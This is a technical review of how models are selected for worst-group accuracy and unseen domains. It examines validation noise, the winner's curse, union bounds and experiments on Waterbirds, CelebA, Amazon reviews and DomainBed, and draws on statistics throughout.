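On Amazon, accuracy for the worst familiar reviewer is 24.0% in both validation and test, while accuracy for the worst new reviewer is 6.3% in validation and 12.0% in test. (The 6.3% looks slightly wrong, since with 75 reviews per reviewer, four correct answers give 5.3% and five give 6.7%.) Average accuracy is only about three points lower for new reviewers than for familiar ones, so the change seems much more serious when measured by the worst reviewer.

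Some of that drop comes from the number of reviewers rather than their novelty. The familiar Amazon sets have 626 reviewers each and the new ones have 1,334, and a minimum over more reviewers tends to be lower. If all the reviewers came from the same population, the worst reviewer across a familiar set and a new set would be a new one 68% of the time. A fair comparison would use equal numbers of reviewers.

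The comparison between new validation reviewers and new test reviewers is more relevant to selection. On Yelp, the worst accuracy drops from 34.0% to 18.0%, while the average drops by only 1.5 points. On Amazon, the worst accuracy rises by 5.7 points and the average hardly moves. Accuracy on the worst validation reviewer is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy on the worst test reviewer, even when the two sets come from similar populations. Selection could still work, though, if the same candidate models do well on difficult reviewers in both sets.

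Model selection is also easier on these datasets than it appears. For IMDB and Yelp, Liu, Zhang and colleagues clustered reviewers by the content of their reviews, then took the familiar reviewers from one cluster and the new ones from another. They did this because an existing version of the Yelp data showed no drop in accuracy on new reviewers. But the new reviewers in the validation and test sets come from the same cluster, so the validation set already includes most of the shift that the test set is meant to represent. A company that launches its product in another country might have no validation users from that country.

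### Choosing a model for an unseen domain

Researchers in domain generalisation work on the case with no shared groups. They train on data from several sources, which they call domains, and test on a new one. In one common dataset, for instance, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that a training method for this problem is incomplete without a rule for selecting models. They built a test suite called DomainBed and compared three rules:

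- Training-domain validation holds back some examples from every training domain, pools them, and selects by accuracy on the pool. It assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains a model without one of the domains and scores it on that domain. It repeats this for each domain, picks the settings with the best average score, and retrains on everything. It assumes that the training and test domains are draws from one population of domains.
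- Oracle selection uses validation examples from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a valid way to benchmark methods, and they limited it to 20 looks per method, at final checkpoints only.

Across seven image datasets, ERM had an average test accuracy of 67.0% with training-domain validation, 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out and 68.9% with the oracle. Leave-one-domain-out came last, which is a little surprising because it imitates the real task most closely. Most of the gap between it and training-domain validation comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label changes from domain to domain. ERM scored 34.2% there with leave-one-domain-out and 52.0% with training-domain validation. On the other six datasets, the gap averages only 0.8 points.

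None of DomainBed's three rules uses a minimum, so it did not test worst-group selection. The distinction between valid and oracle selection still matters for worst-group selection, however. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that it should count as oracle selection, at least for methods that claim not to need group labels. In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) point out that the Waterbirds validation set comes from the test distribution, so selecting on it means selecting on the shift the test measures. Good results on Waterbirds are therefore weak evidence that worst-group selection would work for unfamiliar groups.

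DomainBed's rules are still in use. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, relies mainly on training-domain validation and adds the oracle for comparison. It repeats the familiar objections that the pooled validation set may not represent the test domain and that the oracle leaks information about it.

### Choosing on other kinds of shift

Hanselle and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the validation and test data had different shifts. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, which adds 19 types of corruption in four families: noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital effects such as heavy compression. The candidates came from 32 combinations of five training techniques, each with several settings. For each family in turn, they selected a candidate in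 three ways: by its error on clean photographs, by its average error on the other three families, and by its error on the held-out family itself. They used separate halves of the images for selection and for the final score.

In one run with noise held out, the candidate chosen on clean photographs had an error rate of 48.9% on noisy ones. Choosing on the other three families reduced this to 21.4%, and choosing on noise itself gave 13.8%. Averaging the three runs gives the following error rates:

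| Held-out family | Chosen on clean photographs | Chosen on the other families | Chosen on the held-out family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 44.7% | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| Blur | 23.2% | 14.1% | 13.8% |
| Weather | 14.2% | 11.9% | 10.8% |
| Digital | 14.0% | 11.9% | 10.0% |

Choosing models on the other corruption families gave about three quarters of the improvement from choosing on the test family itself when that family was noise, and nearly all of it when it was blur. The benefit was less reliable for weather and digital effects. In one of the three runs, choosing on other corruptions gave slightly higher error than choosing on clean photographs, with 12.8% against 12.7% for weather and 13.4% against 12.3% for digital effects.

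The total variation bound gave no reason to expect this success. Noisy photographs are not a mixture of blurred, foggy and compressed ones, so the distance is probably close to 1 and the bound guarantees almost nothing. Selection apparently worked because some training techniques help with many corruptions at once. One of the five techniques trains the network on inputs altered slightly to increase its loss. All 36 selections made on other corruption families included it, compared with 16 of the 36 made on clean photographs. It raised the error on fog and contrast changes, which belong to the weather and digital families, and this may be why the transfer to those families was weaker.

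This experiment supports validating on varied shifts, but not selecting by minimum accuracy in particular, because Hanselle and colleagues selected by average error across the other families. They also compared their rule with validation on clean data alone, which is a weak baseline for anyone who already has several groups.

Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, comes closer to testing selection by the lowest domain accuracy. Like leave-one-domain-out validation, the first experiment scores each model on domains it did not train on. The score gives equal weight to the average accuracy over those domains and the lowest. Zaveri compared it with accuracy on pooled validation data, using the same search method and number of candidates. On the dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the new score changed test accuracy by −0.12 points (95% interval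 −1.03 to +0.83). On product reviews from four categories, it lowered accuracy by 0.34 points (interval −0.65 to −0.05).

For a second experiment, Zaveri developed a gentler rule on two image datasets and fixed it before testing it on two others. The rule keeps the 16 of 64 candidates with the best pooled accuracy, then picks the one with the highest robustness score, which is the average accuracy on held-out domains minus the standard deviation between domains. This favours models that do about equally well on every domain. Over 14 new test domains, the average gain over choosing by pooled accuracy was 0.10 points, with an interval from −0.69 to +0.96. All 14 of the rule's choices had a better robustness score on the training domains than the model chosen by pooled accuracy, but only five did better on the test domain, and nine did worse.

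Zaveri offers several possible explanations but doesn't claim to have separated their effects. The known domains may differ from each other in ways that have little to do with how the new one differs from them. A model scored on a held-out domain has also trained on one fewer domain than the final model, so the best settings for the two may differ. A minimum or standard deviation over three domains is noisy. The experiments used a small network and short training runs, so larger models might behave differently.

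The two sets of results are compatible. In the CIFAR-10-C experiment, adding varied corruptions to a validation set that had no shift helped a great deal. Zaveri's pooled validation set already contained every known domain, and giving extra weight to the weakest or most uneven results did not reliably help. For test groups that are truly new, the variety of the validation groups seems to matter more than whether the selection rule uses their average or their minimum.

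## How does a search over many models overfit small validation groups?

The researcher has to estimate each candidate's accuracy on each group from a sample, although the argument so far has treated it as known. The groups that matter most in worst-group selection often have the fewest examples, so even a single model's score is uncertain. Searching over thousands of models adds another source of error.

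### The error in one model's score

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of *p* on a group, and the validation set has *n* independent examples from that group. The measured accuracy varies from sample to sample around *p*, with a standard deviation, called the standard error, of

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 80% accuracy, the standard error of a group's measured accuracy is 3.5 points for the 133 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds validation set. For the smallest group in the skewed version of that set, which has 13 images, it is 11 points. About 95% of samples give a score within two standard errors of the true accuracy, so a model that is truly 80% accurate on a group of 133 could easily score 74% or 86%. With 13 images, scores of 62% and 92% would both be unremarkable. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples, and reducing it to one point takes 1,600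 examples.

Each group's measured accuracy is right on average, but the lowest of them is not. Let $a_g$ be a model's true accuracy on group *g* and $\hat a_g$ its measured accuracy. Whichever group *h* we pick, the minimum over groups is never higher than $\hat a_h$, so its expected value is never higher than $a_h$. This is true of every *h*, including the worst group, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_g \hat a_g\big]\ \le\ \min_g a_g$$

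For any one model, the expected worst-group validation accuracy is at most the true worst-group accuracy. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the minimum is a concave function. Suppose a model is truly 80% accurate on each of four groups, with 133 validation examples per group. If the measured accuracies are treated as independent normal variables, the lowest of the four is on average 1.03 standard deviations below their mean, so the expected worst-group score is about 76.4%. With 13 examples per group, it is about 68%.

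The bias is largest when the groups have equal true accuracy. With two groups of 133 examples, both truly at 80%, the lower of the two measured accuracies is on average 2.0 points below the true worst-group accuracy. If the second group is truly at 85%, the bias is only 0.3 points, because the first group usually has the lower score.

Worst-group selection therefore penalises balanced models. The model with a true accuracy of 80% on all four groups has a better worst group than a lopsided model with 78% on one group and 95% on the other three. But the balanced model's expected worst-group validation accuracy is 76.4%, against 78% for the lopsided one. If the two models' errors are independent, the lopsided model scores higher nearly two thirds of the time.

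Having many groups makes the bias worse. If the ERM model's accuracy were 72.3%, its average, for each of the 1,334 validation reviewers in Amazon-WILDS, the lowest accuracy measured on 75 reviews per reviewer would still be around 55%. The actual minimum was 6.3%, so the model's accuracy does differ between reviewers, but a minimum of 55% would not have been evidence of a difference.

Measures of disparity between groups have a similar bias, because noise raises the highest score and lowers the lowest, making the gap look too wide. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, divided about 5,000 simulated people equally into between 5 and 150 groups and tried six measures of disparity. All six overstated the true disparity, and the error grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. For the variance between groups, the excess is exactly the average squared standard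 error, so a researcher can estimate and subtract it. After such a correction on US census data, some apparent differences between race and age groups were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

The minimum has no equally simple correction, because its bias depends on how close together the true accuracies are. The bootstrap doesn't solve the problem either. It redraws examples from the sample many times to see how much a statistic varies, and each redraw adds noise to what is already in the sample. Lum and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which all the groups were truly equal, and the 95% bootstrap intervals for the uncorrected variance never contained the true value. For the four tied groups above, the average bootstrapped minimum would be about 75%, which is further from the true value than the original 76.4%.

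### The best of many scores

Choosing the highest of many scores biases the chosen score upward, because the winning model is usually both good and lucky. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) traces this effect, known as the winner's curse, to work by Harrison and March (1984) and Smith and Winkler (2006).

Suppose one group is so much harder than the others that it alone determines every candidate's score. All the candidates are truly 80% accurate on it, and their errors are independent. The expected best score then depends on the number of candidates and the size of the group:

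| Candidates | Best score, group of 133 | Best score, group of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 85% | 95% |
| 50 | 88% | over 99% |
| 900 | 90% | 100% |
| 90,000 | 94% | 100% |

Fifty candidates are enough to inflate the score on the larger group by almost eight points. On the smaller one, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the fifty gets every image right. Once one does, searching further can't raise the top score, and the rule has to break ties between candidates at 100%.

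Real candidates are far from independent. Two checkpoints saved one epoch apart, for instance, make nearly the same predictions. Let $c_M$ be the expected maximum of *M* independent standard normal variables, which is 2.25 for 50 candidates. If the errors of every pair of candidates have correlation ρ, the expected best score is approximately

$$p+c_M\,\mathrm{SE}\,\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

The factor $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ appears because shared luck moves all the scores together and gives no candidate an advantage. With a correlation of 0.9, one of any two candidates is right and the other wrong on only about 4 of the 133 images. The best of fifty then scores about 82.5% instead of 88%.

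Correlation also makes it easier to compare two candidates. If two equally accurate candidates differ on a fraction *d* of the examples, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/n}$. If they differ on 4 of 133 images, that is 1.5 points, compared with 4.9 for independent candidates. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) ends a series of training iterations when the worst-group score falls below the best so far by more than 1.96 times the standard error of a single score. At 80% accuracy on 133 examples, this margin is 6.8 points. This margin suits independent models better than successive versions of the same model, which can be compared more precisely.

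Worst-group selection combines two opposing biases: taking the minimum over groups lowers each candidate's score, and taking the maximum over candidates raises the winner's. Suppose all four groups have 133 examples and every candidate's true accuracy is 80% on each group. With one candidate, the expected score is 76.4%. With ten independent candidates, the expected best score is about 80%, which matches the true accuracy, and with fifty it is about 81.5%. The selected model's score may therefore look accurate only because the two biases have cancelled, and the choice of model still depends on noise.

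### Inflated scores and bad choices

Selection optimism concerns the winner's score, and selection regret concerns the choice. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, connect them in a study of experiments that compare several treatments and adopt the best. In the notation used here, with $\theta^*$ for the candidate that is truly best,

$$\underbrace{\hat A(\hat\theta)-A(\hat\theta)}_{\text{optimism}}-\underbrace{\big[A(\theta^*)-A(\hat\theta)\big]}_{\text{regret}}=\hat A(\hat\theta)-A(\theta^*)$$

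The right-hand side compares the winner's score with the best true accuracy among the candidates. When fifty candidates all have a true accuracy of 80%, the optimism is nearly eight points, but the regret is zero because every choice is equally good.

Expected regret is highest when the candidates' true accuracies differ moderately, because a wider gap increases the accuracy lost by choosing the worse candidate but makes that mistake less likely. With two independent candidates and a decisive group of 133 examples, expected regret peaks at about 0.8 points, when their true accuracies are almost four points apart.

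The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that a worse one scores highest by luck. Suppose one candidate has a true accuracy of 84% and 49 others have 80%. If their errors are independent, the best of the 49 scores nearly 88% on average, and the rule picks the better candidate only about 15% of the time. Expected regret is 3.4 points out of a possible 4. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the rule picks the better candidate about 90% of the time. The similarity between real candidates therefore reduces regret as well as optimism, which is probably the main reason large searches on small groups work at all.

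Correcting the score doesn't necessarily improve the choice. Subtracting the same four points from every candidate's score, for example, would not change the ranking. In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that taking the treatment with the highest measured result did best at minimising regret. When the treatments were similar, choosing on one part of the data and estimating on another was better for getting an unbiased estimate of the winner's value. But splitting a validation group of 133 in half raises the standard error from 3.5 to 4.9 points, so the researcher would get a less biased score but choose less reliably.

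Scoring the chosen model on a separate test set removes one of the two biases without making the choice of model worse. The test examples weren't used to choose the model, so its measured accuracy on each group is correct on average. The lowest of those accuracies is still biased downwards if several groups are nearly tied.

A fresh sample also can't correct an error that it shares with the old one. Bastani and colleagues simulated matching refugees to cities in a world where no policy could improve on random assignment. The usual evaluation method, which uses a model to predict how each refugee would have fared elsewhere, still gave an estimated employment gain of around 60%. Splitting the data did not solve the problem in general, because a model can be wrong in the same direction on both halves. Classifiers are easier to evaluate, since the researcher can check each prediction against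 a label. But if the validation and test photographs all came from the same few locations, they would share whatever was unusual about those locations.

### A bound on the whole search

We can limit both optimism and regret without knowing how the candidates are correlated. Take *M* candidates and *G* groups, the smallest of which has $n_{\min}$ examples, and assume that the researcher fixed the list of candidates before looking at the validation data. The argument has four steps:

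1. For one candidate and one group, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error. The probability that measured and true accuracy differ by more than *t* is at most $2e^{-2n_{\min}t^2}$.
2. There are *MG* pairs of a candidate and a group. The chance that at least one pair has an error above *t* is at most the sum of the separate chances, $2MG\,e^{-2n_{\min}t^2}$. This is the union bound, and it holds whether or not the errors are correlated.
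3. Setting that sum equal to a small probability δ and solving for *t* gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2MG/\delta)}{2\,n_{\min}}}$$

4. With probability at least 1 − δ, every measured accuracy is therefore within ε of the truth. The lowest accuracy of each candidate is then within ε too.

Optimism is therefore at most ε. For regret, we can follow the chain from the winner to the best candidate:

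$$A(\hat\theta)\ \ge\ \hat A(\hat\theta)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ \hat A(\theta^*)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ A(\theta^*)-2\varepsilon$$

The middle step holds because the winner has the highest score. The winner's score can be too high by at most ε, and the best candidate's can be too low by at most ε, so regret is at most 2ε.

The number of candidates appears only inside the bound's logarithm, so ε is much more sensitive to the size of the smallest group, which appears outside it. With four groups, a smallest group of 133 and δ = 5%, ε is 14 points for a single candidate, 18 points for 50 and 21 points for 900. If the smallest group has 13 examples instead of 133, ε for 900 candidates rises to 68 points, and the bound is useless. Reducing ε to five points for 900 candidates would take about 2,400 examples in the smallest group. Dividing a fixed validation set into more groups increases ε by more than the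 logarithm alone would, because it also makes the groups smaller. Doubling the number of equal-sized groups increases ε by at least 40%.

The bound is 25 points for the 90,000 candidates per method that Idrissi and colleagues may have compared on Waterbirds. That count assumes that they evaluated one checkpoint per epoch, which the results suggest, since the best epoch for their chosen ERM configuration averaged 257.4 over five runs. Repeating each configuration averages out randomness in training but not in the validation sample, because all five runs are evaluated on the same 133 waterbirds on land.

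These bounds are pessimistic because they allow for the worst possible pattern of errors and count two nearly identical checkpoints as separate candidates. *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) quotes a more general theorem by Tosh and Hsu that counts the distinct ways the models can behave on a sample instead of the models themselves, so it covers infinite families of models. It also allows groups to overlap, as they do in CivilComments. The theorem establishes that the error still shrinks with the square root of each group's size, but its constants are too large to give a useful bound here. For 133 examples, its bound on the error is more than 100 points even for a single model.

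### When earlier scores guide the search

The bound assumes a list of candidates fixed in advance, as in random search. Most people instead choose new candidates based on earlier results. If stronger regularisation helped the worst group, for example, they try more of it. Some search algorithms do this automatically. The later candidates then depend on the validation data, so we have to count every candidate the search might have tried, not just the ones it did try.

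If each score can send the search in one of two directions, 50 scores allow up to about $2^{50}$ paths. The logarithm of the number of paths grows in proportion to the number of scores, *k*, so the error can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$, instead of $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$ for a fixed list. In the example with four groups, the smallest of size 133, ε rises from 18 points for a fixed list of 50 candidates to 39 points for an adaptive search of the same length.

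Adaptive choices can overfit a validation set. Suppose the labels of 133 validation examples are coin tosses, so that every classifier has a true accuracy of 50%. If a researcher makes 50 classifiers that guess at random, the best of them will score about 60% on average. The researcher could instead reverse the answers of every classifier that scored below half and then take a majority vote of all 50. The vote would score about 69% on the same examples and still only 50% on new ones. Researchers do a milder version of this when they combine whatever seemed to help in earlier trials.

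Zhang and colleagues summarise the main methods for reusing held-out data more safely. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, in which the researcher can query the held-out data only through a program. If the training and held-out scores roughly agree, the program returns the training score. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. Blum and Hardt's Ladder, from the same year, was designed for competition leaderboards. It shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, so small lucky gains stay hidden. Hardt's later Shaky Ladder adds noise to this method.

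The added noise comes from differential privacy, a method that limits how much any single record can influence a program's output. Hiding the effect of each example makes it hard for a search to fit the sample's peculiarities. In one version, this protection weakens mainly with how often a score crosses a threshold and much less with how many questions the researcher asks, so failed attempts weaken it very little.

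These remedies can do less for small groups. In a group of 13, one image changes accuracy by 7.7 points. Noise that hides the effect of one image has to be at least about that large, so the program could hardly distinguish 80% accuracy from 88%. *Shaky Prepend* is a training algorithm that uses such noise while repeatedly correcting the group where its predictions can improve most. Its guaranteed upper bound on a group's error is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data, so the guarantee is also weakest for the smallest groups.

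### How large the effect is in practice

Textbooks forbid tuning on the test set because of the winner's curse. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured how much harm such tuning does on five benchmarks: CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D (an artificial dataset of one-dimensional signals), and the language tasks CoLA, MRPC and RTE. For each benchmark, they made 30 runs with each of eight model architectures. Every run drew new training, validation and test sets, trained 30 random configurations, and picked one by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy. They trained 36,000 models in total.

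Their main measure is the gap in test accuracy between the configuration chosen on the test set and the one chosen on the validation set. The two sets were random halves of the same leftover data, so configurations chosen on either half are equally good on average. The test score of the validation-chosen configuration is unbiased because the test half was not used to choose it. The average gap therefore estimates selection optimism for a search over 30 candidates. The last column below gives the optimism expected from the standard error if all 30 candidates were equally good and independent.

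| Benchmark | Examples used for selection | Measured optimism | With 30 equal, independent candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 points | 0.5 points |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.6 points | 1.8 points |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 points | 2.8 points |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.1 points | 3.7 points |
| RTE | 509 | 1.8 points | 4.2 points |

The measured optimism is between a quarter and a half of what it would be if the candidates were independent. Fregonara and colleagues attribute the small effect mainly to the same configuration often being best on both the validation and test sets. This happened in nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, but in only about an eighth of the MRPC runs. Running 100 configurations instead of 30 on a larger version of MNIST-1D hardly changed how often it happened.

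Test-set tuning also had little effect on comparisons between architectures. The ranking was the same under both rules on three benchmarks, and on each of the other two, one adjacent pair swapped places. This holds when every architecture has the same search budget and tuning data. It would be less reassuring when comparing a method with three configurations to one with fifty.

Selection does cause overfitting on these benchmarks, but the effect is mild. It is less clear whether it stays mild for a small validation group. If optimism remained between a quarter and a half of the independent figure, a search over 30 candidates at 80% accuracy would inflate the score by roughly two to three points for a group of 133 examples and six to ten points for a group of 13. This is a long extrapolation, because the smallest sample in the study was nearly four times the size of the first group and 39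 times the size of the second. The fraction was also higher on RTE and MRPC than on CIFAR-10, perhaps because candidates agree less when data are scarce.

The study also scored only one final model per configuration, while a worst-group search usually scores every checkpoint. It used random search, which Fregonara and colleagues call a weak test of adaptive overfitting, and it measured a single search instead of years of reuse by a whole field. It selected by average accuracy, so it did not involve the bias against balanced models. However, candidates often differ more in worst-group accuracy than in average accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned *C* on Waterbirds, worst-group test accuracy rose by 5.9 points, which is large enough to distinguish from the noise in a group of 133.

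The results of Idrissi and colleagues give a rough idea of regret in a real worst-group search. For each of seven methods on four datasets, they list the range of worst-group test accuracies among the five top-ranked configurations. In all 28 cases, the configuration they selected was within 1.1 points of the best of the five. The true regret could be larger, because a configuration outside the top five might have been better. For ERM on Waterbirds, the five ranged from 79.4% to 85.6%, so a slightly different ranking could have lowered worst-group test accuracy by about six points.

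Noise in the criterion can also make worst-group selection harm the worst group. Zhang and colleagues simulated a regression problem in which the settings that were best for the worst group were not best overall. With 26,000 training points, tuning by worst-group loss improved the worst group. With 260, it became unreliable, and tuning one algorithm this way gave a higher worst-group loss than tuning it by total loss. They recommend tuning by overall loss when validation data are scarce. A less drastic option is to average the few worst groups, which *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found steadier than using only the worst.

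Even a short search can fail when groups are extremely small. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) had only two validation images per minority group in most of their datasets and concluded that model selection was unreliable. A candidate that classifies only half of a group correctly has a one in four chance of a perfect score on two images. Among ten independent candidates with that accuracy, at least one would get a perfect score 94% of the time.

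## What do experiments show about the benefit and the size of the validation set needed?

Early experiments found that selecting models by worst-group instead of average validation accuracy could matter more than the choice of training method. The study of Just Train Twice (JTT) was one of the first to show this. JTT trains a second model with extra weight on the first model's mistakes, counting each mistake 100 times on Waterbirds and 50 times on CelebA.

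Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues tuned JTT and two similar methods twice, once for average validation accuracy and once for worst-group validation accuracy. The other two were CVaR DRO, which keeps shifting weight to the training examples with the highest loss, and Learning from Failure, which trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples the biased model gets wrong. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

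| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

All three methods are designed to help the worst group, but when tuned for average accuracy, they all had lower worst-group accuracy than plain ERM tuned for the worst group. ERM tuned this way reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA.

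The main reason seems to be that these methods work only with the right amount of regularisation and training. Tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker regularisation and more epochs. JTT also depends on how long its first model trains. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when that model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and lower outside this range, where the model's mistakes identified the minority groups less well.

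Idrissi and colleagues found a similar effect with a much larger search. They compared seven methods, including four simple ways of making either the classes or the groups equally common in the training data, by reweighting examples or by discarding some from the larger classes or groups. The table gives worst-group test accuracy averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

| Method | Selected by worst group | Selected by average | Drop |
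|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 points |
| JTT | 74.1% | 54.4% | 19.7 points |
| Classes balanced by reweighting | 76.2% | 63.1% | 13.1 points |
| Classes balanced by discarding | 69.6% | 45.2% | 24.4 points |
| Groups balanced by reweighting | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 points |
| Groups balanced by discarding | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 points |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 points |

The weakest method with worst-group selection (69.6%) beat the strongest method with average selection (68.4%). With worst-group selection, the last three methods, which use group labels in training, averaged about six points more than the first four, which don't. Dropping group labels from validation lowered accuracy by more than 16 points on average. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

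Much of this benefit comes from choosing when to stop and how strongly to regularise. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping, six of the seven methods lost 6.5 to 12 points. Balancing the groups by discarding examples lost only 1.5 points, and it also lost the least when models were chosen by average accuracy. Its accuracy stays steady through long training runs, so stopping at the wrong epoch lowers it less.

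### Later evidence on the benefit

Later studies also found that a model with high average validation accuracy can fail on one group. Delzer and Bender trained classifiers with ERM and kept the checkpoint with the highest average validation accuracy. On one set of tissue images, the chosen model had 99.0% validation accuracy but only 9.2% worst-group test accuracy. They didn't select from the same checkpoints by worst-group accuracy, so we can't tell how much that would have helped.

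The benefit isn't always as large as in the early studies. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* presents POTER, which uses a reference set to weight the training examples. On Waterbirds, POTER reached 90.9% worst-group accuracy with group labels and 89.3% with selection by mean validation accuracy. The second version also built its reference set without group labels, so selection accounts for at most part of the 1.6-point difference, unless the two changes partly cancelled out.

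JTT lost 24 points on the same benchmark when its criterion changed. POTER's candidates may have been more similar in quality. Half of the Waterbirds validation images belong to minority groups, so even an unlabelled reference set drawn from them would discourage the model from relying on the background. The good result probably wouldn't hold with a validation set as skewed as the training data.

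*Stylized Meta-Album* found that when group diversity was high, tuning for ordinary accuracy gave slightly higher worst-group test accuracy than tuning for worst-group accuracy.

### Shrinking the validation set

Group labels cost money, so Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues also tested how few of them JTT needs. They cut the validation set to a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of its original size, and tuned JTT again by worst-group accuracy on each smaller set. The group counts below assume that every group shrank in proportion.

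| Validation set | Waterbirds images | Waterbirds on land | Worst-group test accuracy | CelebA images | Blond men | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,199 | 133 | 86.7% | 19,867 | 182 | 81.1% |
| 1/5 | 240 | 27 | 84.0% | 3,973 | 36 | 81.1% |
| 1/10 | 120 | 13 | 86.9% | 1,987 | 18 | 81.1% |
| 1/20 | 60 | 7 | 76.0% | 993 | 9 | 82.2% |

The only large drop is on Waterbirds, when the validation set is a twentieth of its original size. The paper's caption for these results places the drop on CelebA, but its figures and text put it on Waterbirds. The smaller changes probably mean little. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, so the rise from 81.1% to 82.2% amounts to two photographs. The identical scores at the three larger sizes suggest that the search picked the same model each time.

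JTT did surprisingly well with only 13 waterbirds on land in the validation set, since scores on such a small group are noisy. Even the worst result in the table is better than selection by average accuracy. On Waterbirds, worst-group selection with 60 labelled images gave a worst-group accuracy of 76.0%, compared with 62.5% for average selection with all 1,199. On CelebA, worst-group selection with 993 labelled images gave 82.2%, compared with 40.6% for average selection with nearly 20,000.

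Waterbirds and CelebA had similar numbers of minority examples in the smallest validation sets, so group size alone doesn't explain why results got worse only on Waterbirds. The search on Waterbirds was longer, with nine combinations of the first model's training time, learning rate and regularisation, and up to 300 epochs of training for each final model. CelebA had six combinations and 50 epochs. If every epoch produced a candidate, there were about 2,700 candidates on Waterbirds and 300 on CelebA for each weight tried on the misclassified examples. Neighbouring checkpoints are nearly identical, but the longer search still gave more chances to pick a model that scored well by luck. The result could also depend on which seven birds happened to remain in the validation set.

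*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) presents selective last-layer finetuning (SELF). This method adjusts only the last layer of a trained network, using held-out examples on which the network's predictions differ from those of an earlier checkpoint. SELF needs no group labels for training, but LaBonte and colleagues used half of the validation set, with group labels, to choose settings. They report that SELF remains robust when only 1% of those labels are used for this purpose.

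One per cent of half the Waterbirds validation set is about six images, and a random draw of that size has roughly an even chance of including no waterbirds on land. On CelebA, the same fraction is about 99 photographs, with about a 40% chance of including no blond men. Accuracy can't be measured on a group with no examples, and a group with a single example can only score 0% or 100%.

So a sample this small can't have ranked SELF's candidates accurately by their worst group. It seems more likely that most were good. They all share the same network up to the last layer, so they can differ less than separately trained networks can. The SELF result therefore doesn't show that 1% of the labels would be enough for another method.

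### Two validation images per minority group

Delzer and Bender got much worse results with very small groups. They wanted to imitate fields such as medical imaging, where data are scarce and the validation set has the same spurious correlation as the training set. They used five image datasets:

- Squares: the model judges the brightness of a small square, and the spurious attribute is the brightness of the background.
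- CelebA Smiling: the model decides whether a person is smiling, and the spurious attribute is the opacity of an added watermark.
- CelebA Blond: the model detects blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender.
- Camelyon17: the model looks for cancer in tissue images, and the spurious attribute is the hospital, which affects the colour of the image.
- Follicles: the model judges the maturity of ovarian follicles, and the spurious attribute is their size.

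For each of the first four, they made two versions with 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the spurious correlation affects both classes, and the four groups have 98, 2, 2 and 98 validation images. In the asymmetric version, only one class is skewed, and the groups have 50, 50, 98 and 2. Follicles was too small to resample, so it kept its natural proportions, with roughly a dozen validation images in its smallest group. The other four datasets had much larger test sets, with at least 1,600 images each.

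Delzer and Bender didn't strictly use worst-group selection. For every method but one, they chose the candidate with the highest mean accuracy over the four groups, because they considered no group more important than another. In the symmetric version, getting one more minority image right raises this mean by 12.5 points, as much as getting 49 more majority images right. Worst-group accuracy would be even coarser, because accuracy on a group of two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

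A poor model can easily look perfect on two images, and having two such groups doesn't help much. A candidate that is right on minority images only half the time, like a coin flip, will get all four in the symmetric validation set right one time in 16. If 50 such candidates make independent errors, the chance that at least one gets all four right is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^{50}\approx 96\%$$

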